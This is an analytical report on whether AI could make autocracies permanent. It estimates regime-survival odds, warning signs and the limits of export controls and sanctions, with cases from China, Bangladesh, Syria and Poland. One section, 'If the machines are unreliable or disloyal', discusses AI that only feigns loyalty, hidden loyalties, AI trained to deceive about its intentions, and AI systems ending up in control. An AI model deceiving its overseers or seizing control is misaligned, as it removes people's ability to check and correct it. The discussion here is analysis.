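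Economic failure brings down governments mainly by giving insiders and crowds a reason to act. To remove that threat, AI would have to make the country richer or make its poverty harmless to the ruler. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could allow growth of 10% to 20% a year. If machines did most of the work, a ruler could keep his forces supplied while the population went hungry, as Stalin and Mao did with much cruder means. But he would depend on chips, electricity and spare parts, and most autocracies would have to buy the chips abroad.

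Autocracies can also end because insiders choose to end them, as they did in Spain after Franco. AI does not prevent this unless the rulers want it to. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. An autocracy whose machines were perfectly loyal to a ruling family would be one example, and it would last only as long as each generation of the family wanted it to.

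### One open exit decides the result

Some arithmetic shows how much it matters if even one way for a regime to end remains open. Suppose a large autocracy has a 3% chance of ending in any year, within the historical range of 2% to 5%, and that insiders account for 1.2 percentage points of this, changes the rulers choose themselves for 0.7, uprisings for 0.6, the leader's death for 0.3 and war for 0.2. The split is invented, but it roughly follows the historical record, in which coups are the most common cause. Economic failure has no share of its own because it works through the other causes. Adding chances this small gives very nearly the right total.

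| What AI does | Yearly chance of ending | Years until survival is a coin flip | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 23 | 5% | effectively zero |
| Cuts every risk by 90% | 0.3% | 231 | 74% | 5% |
| Cuts every risk by 99%, except changes the rulers choose | 0.72% | 96 | 48% | 0.07% |
| Cuts every risk by 99% | 0.03% | 2,310 | 97% | 74% |

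In the third row, AI has almost eliminated coups, uprisings, war and the danger of a leader's death, but the government still has only an even chance of surviving 96 years. Removing those four risks completely would raise the figure to only 99 years. A government that reduced all its risks by 90% would be likely to last longer than one that perfected its police and drones but sometimes had a leader who loosened control, as Gorbachev did.

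Only the government in the last row could be called permanent. If one year in each century carried a 20% risk of collapse, that government's chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall from 74% to about 8%.

Permanence can't be ignored, even though an assessor will be unsure whether AI can do what the last row requires. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI cuts every risk by 99% and a 90% chance that it changes nothing. The chance that a government lasts 1,000 years is then 10% of 74%, or about 7%. Averaging the yearly chances of ending instead gives 2.7%, which wrongly implies that practically no government would last that long. Over very long periods, nearly all of the probability of survival comes from the possibility that AI can cut the risks this much. Even a modest chance of that matters more than whether an ordinary autocracy's yearly risk is 2% or 5%.

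### How likely it is

In his briefing for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment without end possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%, or about 1 in 330

An earlier version divided the problem differently and multiplied 10%, 3% and 1% to get about 1 in 30,000. The two versions differ a hundredfold, so neither is much use as a measurement, though the steps do show where people disagree. Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, which is fairly close to Clare's guess of 0.3%.

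Clare's 25% estimate for an attempt seems low. Rulers have already tried to extend their lives with methods that had little chance of working. North Korea's founder, Kim Il-Sung, had transfusions of young people's blood, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on longevity research that reportedly produced a yoghurt drink. If a method that worked became available, several rulers would have the chance to use it over a century, and only one of them would have to try.

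The 5% for success refers to a very demanding outcome, a decisive advantage over rivals. Clare also lists a route he calls "One country is lost", in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large state with technology it might have bought, copied or stolen. He thinks taking over a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarian rule to shape the long-term future.

A critic of the earlier figure similarly thought such a government was considerably more likely to control a substantial part of humanity's future than all of it, and put the chance of partial control at perhaps more than 1%. Autocracies produce roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's output. They often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, so not every other country would necessarily resist. Democracies might also decide that freeing another population was not worth a war. The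 1% is as much a guess as Clare's numbers, but partial control must be more likely than total control, since a government can keep part of the world without defeating the rest.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists institutions enforced by AGI and a global concentration of power among several developments that could fix the course of the future for an extremely long time. He thinks it fairly likely that the means to do this will exist within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident that it will happen.

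### If the machines are unreliable or disloyal

The whole argument fails if nobody can make AI reliably loyal, but that would not necessarily help the population. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem, the AI systems themselves could end up in control. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about coups, where a plotter might seize power with AI that only appeared loyal and then lose it to that AI. The ruler's subjects have no reason to hope for this outcome, even though he has good reason to fear it.

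Ordinary unreliability is a better reason to doubt that control could become permanent. An automated police force could misread its orders, or an opponent could hack it. If such failures had a 0.5% chance of toppling the government each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 138 years, even with no other weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack could do far more damage where power is centralised.

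The dictator's dilemma would also return in a new form, since a ruler would have to tell a loyal AI system from one that only acted loyal. Unlike a general, an AI system can be copied and reset, so he could put thousands of copies through a staged coup. This test works only if the AI can't tell the staged coup from a real one. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that developers could already train AI to deceive people about its intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect hidden loyalties to become much harder to find, though detection methods should improve too.

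### Rivals and new inventions

Caplan thought it highly implausible that one country could keep a monopoly on an AI breakthrough for long enough to subdue the others. But Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because each generation can help to build the next, so a leader might pull further ahead. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast of a 40% chance that better software alone brings as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research as in the previous three years. If so, a lead of a few months could be an enormous advantage.

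They also give reasons to expect the opposite. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, which lets poorer developers catch up, and spies can steal finished models. I would not treat either side as settled, and a government making plans shouldn't either.

Even if a balance between rivals protected countries from each other, it would not protect people from their own governments. Amodei warns that the world could split into autocratic blocs that each repress their own population, as in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan had already argued, in discussing the same novel, that if every country were poor and brutal, officials who travelled abroad would see nothing to make them doubt their own system.

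New inventions have often upset rulers in ways nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread, but they argue that no invention would let a powerless group overtake an institution that already dominated the world, and that the institution could halt research if it had to. A government with foreign rivals can't safely halt research, so it has to accept inventions whose political effects it can't predict. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that technology also gives rebels new tools, such as encrypted messages, though he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control. Amodei is more pessimistic because he thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend people against a state's AI tools. Citizens could run open-weight models, but the state would have far more computing power.

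### One locked country in a free world

The most practical of these disputes is whether a single country could be locked in while others stay free. Davidson and colleagues say in a footnote that if a coup's leaders controlled only one state, outsiders could prevent them from locking in their rule. Caplan's 0.1% estimate for a world that keeps its independent countries offers some support for this view, although it concerns a world government, not a single state.

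AI could weaken the pressure that Caplan relied on. A closed country used to stagnate because its people could not learn from foreigners. If AI systems did its research, it might keep up without letting its officials see how others live. Many autocracies don't need to hide the outside world. Caplan thinks autocratic but not totalitarian governments face only a mild version of the dilemma, because many of them give their citizens reasonable prosperity.

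Suppose loyal AI prevented a regime from ever ending from within, even through its rulers' change of heart, but free countries still had a 0.2% chance each year of bringing it down by war, pressure or example. The regime would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years and a 14% chance of lasting 1,000. For the people living under it and their grandchildren, that would be effectively permanent. These figures assume that free countries survive and remain willing to act for centuries.

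Today's autocracies are nowhere near permanent control. None has an automated army or officials it can trust completely, and the measured effect of digital repression on regime survival is small or zero. Current tools could plausibly make an autocratic government harder to remove for a generation. Permanent control of one country would require loyal AI in nearly every important post, rulers who never relent, and no outside intervention.

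The last of the three may be the easiest to obtain. Outsiders might well decide that confronting a nuclear-armed state is too dangerous. Davidson and colleagues add that countries could sign treaties not to interfere with one another, and that those treaties could also be locked in.

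## Estimating how much time is left

Every autocracy still needs police, soldiers and engineers who follow orders, so outsiders have time to influence how entrenched these governments become. Some writers have estimated how much time is left, but their dates differ mostly because they refer to different events. Only some of those events matter to a foreign ministry worried about a police state.

### Why the dates differ

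*Before AGI arrives* (Sucha, 2025), a policy brief for the European University Institute, gives the most exact estimate. It says democracies have three to five years, between 2025 and 2030, to set up effective governance of AI before AGI might emerge. Sucha argues that AI capabilities are growing exponentially while governments make policy at their usual speed, and that private companies control 85% to 90% of the computing power and talent. He calls for international coordination and €5 billion a year of public investment, and warns that democracies that don't act in time risk losing power permanently.

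Nearly two years of that period have passed. But Sucha is writing about whether democracies can govern AI companies. An assessor can't use 2030 to estimate when a police state will finish its surveillance system, because his reasoning doesn't cover how long that takes.

Sucha's date also depends on when AGI is expected. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written with the research organisation RAND Europe, considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes expert opinion as sharply divided. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it could take five to ten years if a few big breakthroughs come, while Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested a date before 2030. If AGI took until 2040, Sucha's argument would give democracies another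 decade.

The definition of AGI matters as much as the date. The Centre for Future Generations means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful *cognitive* work. Such a system could replace censors, analysts and clerks, but a ruler would still need people to break up a crowd until he had enough capable robots, which could take many more years. The gap may be shorter if Tom Davidson is right. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warns that AI systems may start to improve themselves in a runaway loop that compresses decades of technological development into years. In that case, extrapolating from today's pace will overestimate the time left.

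Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, considers the automation of work and war particularly likely in the next five to ten years, or by about 2031 to 2036. He argues that rulers gave people the vote partly because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and that automation would remove this need. He bases the historical argument on a review of other people's research, some of it contested, and he assumes the five-to-ten-year timeline without deriving it.

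Other writers think the necessary technology is already here. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) makes this case mainly about the United States, where federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that ties an anonymous account to a real person. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information, drawn from both democracies and autocracies. It finds that the features that help authoritarian rule do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. This fits the Xinjiang police platform, which seems to have used simple rules to select people for detention. A government could therefore complete a system of control long before AGI, and forecasts of AGI would not help predict when.

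### Three ways the window could close

An assessor will get further by asking what outsiders would lose, and when. Three developments would each take away a different kind of influence.

The time left to prevent a state's control system runs out when the system is finished, though outsiders may still be able to weaken it after that, and the government can still fall. A finished system works across agencies and regions, so the number of cameras doesn't show whether a system is finished. A better test is whether a police officer in one province can see a stranger's travel, bank and phone records from another province.

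Export controls and sanctions on surveillance equipment lose most of their force if the state stops depending on foreign suppliers. Western governments can lose their influence even earlier, if the state switches to Chinese suppliers. When the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan, the government brought in China's Geedge Networks. Pakistan still depended on foreigners, but Western governments had lost their influence over that part of its system. The time they have to act can therefore run out while China still has influence.

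If enforcement no longer needs many people, the ruler no longer has to fear that his police will refuse to act. This would be the most serious of the three changes, because insiders and wavering security forces have ended many autocracies, and it is the only one that could bring a government near lock-in. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* adds that civil servants who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate have often protected democracies too, so an elected government can lose this check before it becomes an autocracy.

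| Development | Signs that it is close | Signs that it is some way off |
|---|---|---|
| The control system is complete | One identity number joins police, bank, health and travel records nationwide; an alert in one city reaches officers in another | Officers enter data by hand; agencies refuse to share records; companies still advertise for censors |
| The state no longer needs foreign suppliers | New police contracts specify domestic chips and models; systems keep working after a foreign company leaves | Agencies buy through resellers; foreign engineers handle repairs and updates |
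| Enforcement needs few people | Fines, travel bans and frozen accounts follow an alert with no human review; one central command controls armed drones; detentions rise while police numbers fall | The government keeps raising police pay and recruiting; it calls in militias or the army when crowds gather |

No single sign is enough to estimate how much time is left. Checkpoints in Xinjiang already penalize people automatically, but the region still needed thousands of officials to visit households. An assessor can also learn little from a government's purchase of armed drones for a border war until it gives its interior ministry control of them.

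Weak oversight is another warning sign. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody really enforces. According to Bernard's *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026), they looked for such features across ten stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its current use. An assessor can also look for them by asking how often a court or review board has refused a surveillance request, since a board that has never refused one is probably symbolic.

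### Where governments stand in late 2026

China has gone furthest in building such a system. Its police have facial recognition, linked records and a national internet filter, and its companies make nearly all of the equipment and the language models. The main thing it still wants from abroad is better AI chips. When outsiders last saw inside the system, Xinjiang's platform did not appear to be connected to the rest of the country. The police response to the 2022 protests showed that enforcement still takes a great many people. Outsiders have almost no chance left of stopping China from building the system, but they still have some influence over its access to better chips, and the Communist Party still relies on people to carry out its orders.

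Russia is behind China on all three counts. Moscow's cameras and the conscription records are linked well enough to catch individuals, but the evidence comes mostly from Moscow and a few other cities. Russian companies write face-matching software, though Lena Masri, reporting for Reuters, connected the Moscow system with chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia. The war in Ukraine has given the army extensive experience with armed drones, but human operators fly most of them, and the state has not used them to police its own cities.

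Iran's government needed extreme violence, rather than cameras, to survive the protests of January 2026, and it buys much of its equipment abroad. This suggests that it depends more on the loyalty of its forces than China's government does.

A typical importing state has expensive parts of a surveillance system and no way to replace them. Bencherif (2026), in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, cites a March 2026 study which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria alone spent over $470 million, and the other ten averaged roughly $150 million each. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the technology, and Israeli companies provided other parts. The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime. They also found that the cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise or protests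 have happened.

Bencherif's most worrying point is that AI can make searchable the phone, tax and bank records that these states have collected for decades, which their secret services never had enough staff to read. This doesn't require a long construction project, so an importing state could complete its surveillance system sooner than its camera purchases suggest.

He also argues that a regime that uses surveillance rarely needs to punish anyone. If so, it could enforce its rule with few people even without robots, but only while the population stays afraid.

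### What happens to the systems when a government falls

A window that closes when a government builds a surveillance system might reopen if the next government dismantles it. Bangladesh is a good test because the party now in power was the main opposition when the state bought the equipment. The Report's *AL spent $190 million on surveillance tech to suppress opposition* gives the total spent under Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League (AL). The EU's asylum agency, citing the UN human rights office, reports that the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC) led the surveillance (EUAA, 2025).

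Conditions improved after Hasina fled in August 2024. Freedom House's *Bangladesh* reports that internet freedom improved significantly and credits the interim government with ending several repressive practices, though the country's total score is still only 45 out of 100.

The NTMC survived. The Daily Star's *Officials debate abolishing NTMC* describes a meeting at which Taiyeb, an official with the rank of state minister, argued for closing it and requiring court approval for every phone tap. He pointed out that a former head of the agency was under arrest for crimes against humanity. Senior officers wanted to keep the NTMC or something like it. One asked how he could get a court order at two in the morning in an emergency, and another said that stopping drug smugglers depended on immediate intelligence. These are serious arguments that police in any democracy might make. They also show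 why surveillance agencies outlive the governments that abuse them, since the same equipment catches both smugglers and dissidents.

The interim government issued an ordinance that formally banned internet shutdowns and, on paper, replaced the NTMC with a Centre for Information Support. *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and rights groups, welcomed the ban but objected that the new centre would have broad surveillance powers and that the home secretary would chair the council overseeing it.

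The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won the election of February 2026. About a week later, the NTMC was extended for another year because its replacement had not yet been built. The Daily Star's *Govt okays Tk 95cr for NTMC’s new equipment* reports that ministers then approved 949.5 million taka, nearly $8 million, to expand the agency's system for blocking and filtering the internet. The order includes three firewalls that can read the content of traffic, and equipment for six data centres. Since the NTMC is due to close in February 2027, the purchase suggests that somebody expects it or its successor to continue this work.

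Other parts of the old order have come back too. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) describes at least four arrests over social media posts in the new government's first months, including one for a cartoon about a lawmaker's joke in parliament. A proposed law would punish spreading rumours with up to ten years in prison, and "authorised agencies" would help enforce it. A home ministry source said this meant the NTMC (Prothom Alo, *10 years’ imprisonment for spreading rumours, disinformation*). The government also renamed the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit that faces credible allegations of killings and torture. Amnesty International complained in a letter that the battalion's staff, powers and resources had moved to the new unit without vetting (Prothom Alo, *Amnesty voices concern over 3 laws in letter to Law Minister*). By late November, a group of organisations was asking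 the government to restore safeguards that it had removed (Access Now, *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, 2026).

Data is harder to get back than equipment, because closing an agency does not recover copies that are already on sale. In September 2026, reporters working on Prothom Alo's *Personal security* bought a minister's phone records from an online seller within hours. The file showed whom he had called over three months and where he had been at the time. The minister checked it against his phone and found it accurate. Such records sell for about 1,050 taka, less than $10. The report does not show that the data leaked from the NTMC, and phone companies also hold it.

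Only two years and four months have passed since Hasina fell, and Bangladesh spent about a year and a half of that under an interim government with no mandate from voters, so it may yet do better. Its citizens can also vote out the BNP, which they could not do with Hasina. But they have not been able to get rid of the machinery of her rule, and any future leader who wants to rule as she did could use it.

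Syria's collapse was much more abrupt. When Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, his intelligence agencies fell apart within days. Syrians looking for missing relatives searched the abandoned offices and prisons, and people burned or carried off many of the files. The new authorities announced the end of the old agencies in January 2025 and set up their own. Much of Assad's archive was on paper, which made it easy to scatter, but its loss also deprived families and courts of evidence. A successor government has to secure the records and stop using them at the same time, which is hard for people who have just won a civil war.

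Poland is the easiest case, because its elections still worked and the tool was a single rented product. The government that lost the 2023 election had used Pegasus, the Israeli spyware. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that the state had targeted 578 people with it between 2017 and 2022. Pegasus depends on its maker's support, so a buyer can lose access to it without anyone having to dismantle it. Holding people to account went more slowly. Former officials refused to testify to the parliamentary inquiry, and in September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous governing majority had appointed, declared the inquiry unlawful. The broader surveillance laws also stayed in force after the election, and in May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they lacked adequate safeguards.

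In these three cases, the systems lost the most where they depended on a foreign company or collapsed along with the state, and the least where a working bureaucracy inherited them. This is a reason to treat building a domestic system as hard to reverse, even where the government is likely to fall.

### Acting on an uncertain deadline

Early enthusiasts expected the internet to free people from tyranny, the political scientist Ian Bremmer recalls in Nepali Times. They seemed to be right for some years, through the uprisings in eastern Europe and the Arab Spring, until governments and large companies learned to use the data. Bremmer now thinks AI could make closed systems more stable than open ones, but he expects closed societies to become more fragile first, and he gives no date. If he is right about the order, the best opportunities for outside help may come in the next few years, while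 autocracies are still adjusting.

He takes some hope from the printing press, railways and broadcasting, each of which disrupted politics until new institutions restored a balance. This is only mildly reassuring, because those institutions often took generations to appear and none of the inventions could replace a ruler's police. Von Knebel notes that some experts expect fully autonomous weapons to reach non-state groups within two decades, which could help a ruler's opponents but would also arm people nobody wants to have them.

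Believing in a false deadline can do great harm. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq partly by saying that waiting was too dangerous, but the weapons they feared turned out not to exist. A minister who wrongly believes that everything will be settled by 2030 could needlessly back a coup, cut a whole population off from modern software, or threaten a nuclear-armed state. Governments can also use a deadline to excuse surveillance at home.

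Delaying a measure also carries a risk, which depends on how long the measure takes to work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2040. The table shows the chance that it arrives before a measure has taken effect.

| Time the measure needs | Start at the end of 2026 | Start at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (a trade restriction) | 0% | 5% |
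| 5 years (a new court system for approving wiretaps) | 20% | 50% |
| 8 years (replacing a national surveillance agency) | 50% | 80% |

Waiting three years adds 5 percentage points to the risk for the quick measure and 30 for each of the slow ones. These percentages are rough, because AGI could arrive before 2030 and its arrival would not close the window by itself. Under most changes to the dates, though, waiting would still add more risk for the slow measures than for the quick one. Outsiders should start slow, low-risk work now, without waiting for agreement about AGI, and keep drastic measures for countries where the signs have changed.

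Some of the slow work can begin before a government falls. The NTMC lasted an extra year because no replacement existed. Exiled lawyers, engineers and opposition politicians could draft a surveillance law, a plan for securing the archives and a list of officers to vet, so that a new government does not have to choose between keeping the old agency and having none.

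## Restricting surveillance technology and its abuse

Trade restrictions are among the fastest measures outside governments can take, because these governments already have legal power over what their own companies sell. They can also block imports made with forced labour, freeze the assets of officials responsible for abuses, and let victims sue the suppliers of the surveillance technology.

### The American blacklist

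An export control is a law that forbids selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Most export controls apply to particular goods, but the US Entity List applies to particular buyers. Anyone sending a listed organisation an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if the item is an ordinary server or a reseller ships it from another country.

Officials can list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

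The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) applied this tool to the repression in Xinjiang, listing 20 police bodies and eight companies. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlyTek, which built Shanghai's 206 System. Officials now refuse by default to license nearly everything these organisations want. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this appeared to be the first time the bureau had listed companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods subject to US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) added nine more Chinese organisations the following June. In November 2021 it listed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus.

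The best evidence that a listing can change a company's behaviour comes from Sandvine, the Canadian company that had left Pakistan in 2023. The United States listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its equipment to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries that it considered undemocratic, and the United States removed it from the list that October. The listing threatened Sandvine's survival because the company depended on Western suppliers, investors and customers, as few Chinese surveillance companies do.

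### Europe's human-rights clause

Many surveillance products are not on the EU's list of controlled goods, but Article 5 of its 2021 export regulation lets governments control their export. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that a cyber-surveillance product may be used for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter discovers the risk itself, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A member state can also require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists national measures of this kind.

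Companies applied 320 times to export cyber-surveillance products from the EU in 2024, according to Mulassano's *Dual-use goods*. That year member states refused 487 exports of dual-use goods of every kind, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. The refused exports were worth €200 million, compared with €77.6 billion in authorised trade, so governments blocked about 0.3% by value. China was the largest destination, with 25% of the total, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026).

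These totals don't separate out refusals that concerned surveillance, let alone those that concerned Article 5. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* describes a related complaint from Human Rights Watch. The Commission's guidelines have governments report types of technology separately from destinations, which makes it hard to tell which country bought what.

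The clause is also narrower than it sounds, because the regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance" of people through information and telecommunication systems. This definition fits spyware and phone interception well. But an exporter can argue that it excludes a camera on a lamp post, which is in full view, even if police later search the footage for protesters.

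### Import bans and sanctions on officials

Since June 2022, US customs officers have had to presume that any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour. The same presumption applies to goods from companies on a list kept by a task force that the Department of Homeland Security leads. Importers have to prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. By mid-2025, officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth over $3.5 billion and refused entry to more than half of them. The list had 144 names by then.

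The American law is strong because it puts the burden of proof on importers, and no outsider can freely inspect a factory in Xinjiang. The EU's ban, which applies from December 2027, covers forced labour anywhere in the world, but the authorities must prove it. Both laws can make forced labour less profitable. But the American one mostly affects products such as cotton, tomatoes and the raw material for solar panels, and there is little reason to expect it to weaken the police's surveillance systems.

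Sanctions can also target individual officials. Under the US Global Magnitsky programme, the Treasury, after consulting the State and Justice departments, can freeze the American assets of people involved in serious human rights abuse or corruption and forbid Americans to do business with them. By the end of 2024 it had named roughly 700 people and organisations. In July 2020 it named Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's top official in Xinjiang. The EU, Britain and Canada sanctioned four other Xinjiang officials and a police body in March 2021, and China retaliated against European politicians and scholars the same day. Any EU member government can block such sanctions, because all of them have to agree.

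Chen lost his Xinjiang post in December 2021 but stayed in the party's Politburo until the following autumn, so there is little sign that the sanctions damaged his career. An official with no money or family abroad has little to lose from sanctions, and they could tie him more closely to the ruler because he has nowhere else to go. Sanctions are more likely to encourage defections if the governments imposing them explain what officials must do to get off the list.

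### Spyware and the Pall Mall Process

Restricting spyware is harder politically because many of its buyers are democracies. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. In Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice that asks them to control exports, vet suppliers, supervise their own agencies and consider penalties for abuse.

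The code is voluntary, and each government decides for itself whether something calls for action, so nobody can count how often governments have used it, as they could count the entries on a blacklist. Israel, where NSO and several of its competitors began, did not endorse the code. Greece and Italy endorsed it despite their own recent spyware scandals.

The United States, acting alone, has imposed most of the penalties so far. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned seven people and six companies linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. It lifted the sanctions on three of the people in December 2025. A spyware maker deciding whether to sell to an abusive government would probably pay more attention to that reversal than to the code.

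### Who sells to autocracies

Restrictions matter less if few of the countries imposing them were selling to autocracies. To find out who sells, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), who also studied unrest in Chinese prefectures, collected announcements of surveillance AI deals between countries from 2008 to 2021. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* reports 1,636 deals, with China the largest exporter at 250 and the United States second at 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

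| Supplier | Deals per strong democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Chinese companies sell more surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies, while American companies sell more to strong democracies, which are generally richer. To account for wealth and distance, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than expected from its exports of the other technologies. For the United States, the difference was close to zero.

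The United States could achieve little alone. On average, its companies supplied about 9% of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies, and Chinese companies about 26%. Nearly two-thirds came from other countries. Germany, for example, was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which manage and monitor whole cities. An American ban would therefore have prevented only about 9% of the deals, even if no competitor had taken the customers. Cooperation from other suppliers could matter more than a stricter American rule.

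Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their purchases did not rise beforehand. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. The purchases also coincided with less fair elections and more media bias, though this doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline. A licensing office could check applications more strictly as soon as protests break out in the buyer's country, when the government is most likely to want the equipment for repression.

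The data come from company announcements, and American companies may be less likely to announce deals with embarrassing customers, but the main results held when Beraja and colleagues left the United States out of the comparison. A bigger limitation is that they searched for deals in surveillance AI, so they probably missed most sales of the ordinary servers, databases and chips that police systems run on.

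### American companies and the Chinese police

The Associated Press investigated that trade using leaked emails, government blueprints, thousands of purchasing records and more than 100 interviews. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years. German, Japanese and Korean companies took part on a much smaller scale. According to the blueprints, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 on the Golden Shield, the police network whose effects Xu measured. The companies that replied said they had followed the law, and IBM said any such relationships were old.

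Controls on the sale of a surveillance program can miss other software based on it. IBM owned i2, which helps police find connections between people, and licensed a Shanghai company called Landasoft to sell it. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. By then Landasoft knew the product well, and leaked emails show that it based its own software on i2. That software ran the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017. Most of them were detained.

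American sales of surveillance technology to China slowed considerably after 2019, which Kang attributes to public outrage and sanctions. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the sanctions came in. But Chinese police still use Nvidia and Intel chips, and still pay to maintain older American equipment.

### What happened to the blacklisted companies

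The Entity List restricts what Hikvision can buy from American suppliers, but it doesn't stop Chinese police from buying the company's cameras. About 70% of Hikvision's sales were in China when the United States added it to the list. The revenues below are from the companies' annual reports, in billions of yuan.

| Company | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Change, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 | +60% |
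| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 | +23% |
| iFlyTek | 10.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 | +132% |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | +25% |

All four companies were larger five years after the listing, but they might have grown faster without it. Hikvision's revenue had more than tripled in the five years before 2019, and its profit in 2024 was slightly lower than in 2019. But China's property slump and the poor finances of its local governments also reduced demand for cameras, and the figures don't show how much of the slowdown the listing caused. SenseTime's total is a poor measure of its surveillance business, since by 2024 it earned most of its money from generative AI.

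In December 2021, as SenseTime prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury also forbade Americans to invest in it. The company postponed the sale for a few weeks, then raised about $740 million with help from Chinese state-backed funds. A government that considers a company important can replace foreign investors, at some cost to itself.

### Why the controls fall short

The most obvious problem with Western restrictions is that buyers have other suppliers. Up to 80% of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese-made and sold under Russian brands, according to Global Voices. Iran has bought filtering and surveillance equipment from Chinese companies, including the blacklisted Hikvision, and facial recognition software from Russia. Restrictions are more useful against buyers who need one of the few things that Chinese and Russian companies can't yet match, above all advanced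 chips, or who have already built their systems around Western software. Engineers told the AP that the Xinjiang police preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign databases and cloud software.

Export rules for dual-use goods are hard to write. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran US export controls under President Obama, asked whether the US should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 would store data about a dissident. His colleague Kevin Wolf began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in 2016, but he thought that 99% of the uses of such technology were harmless and that banning cameras able to read faces would "blow up international trade". Both men appear in a second AP investigation, which Broadband Breakfast published as *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*.

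Their objection is a good one against banning a type of product everywhere, but much weaker against refusing to supply a particular police force, because the seller already knows who the customer is. American law got this wrong for decades. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, Congress restricted police equipment such as helmets and handcuffs. Officials later warned sex shops about shipping novelty handcuffs to China, while companies could legally sell Chinese police the servers and software to store and compare fingerprints.

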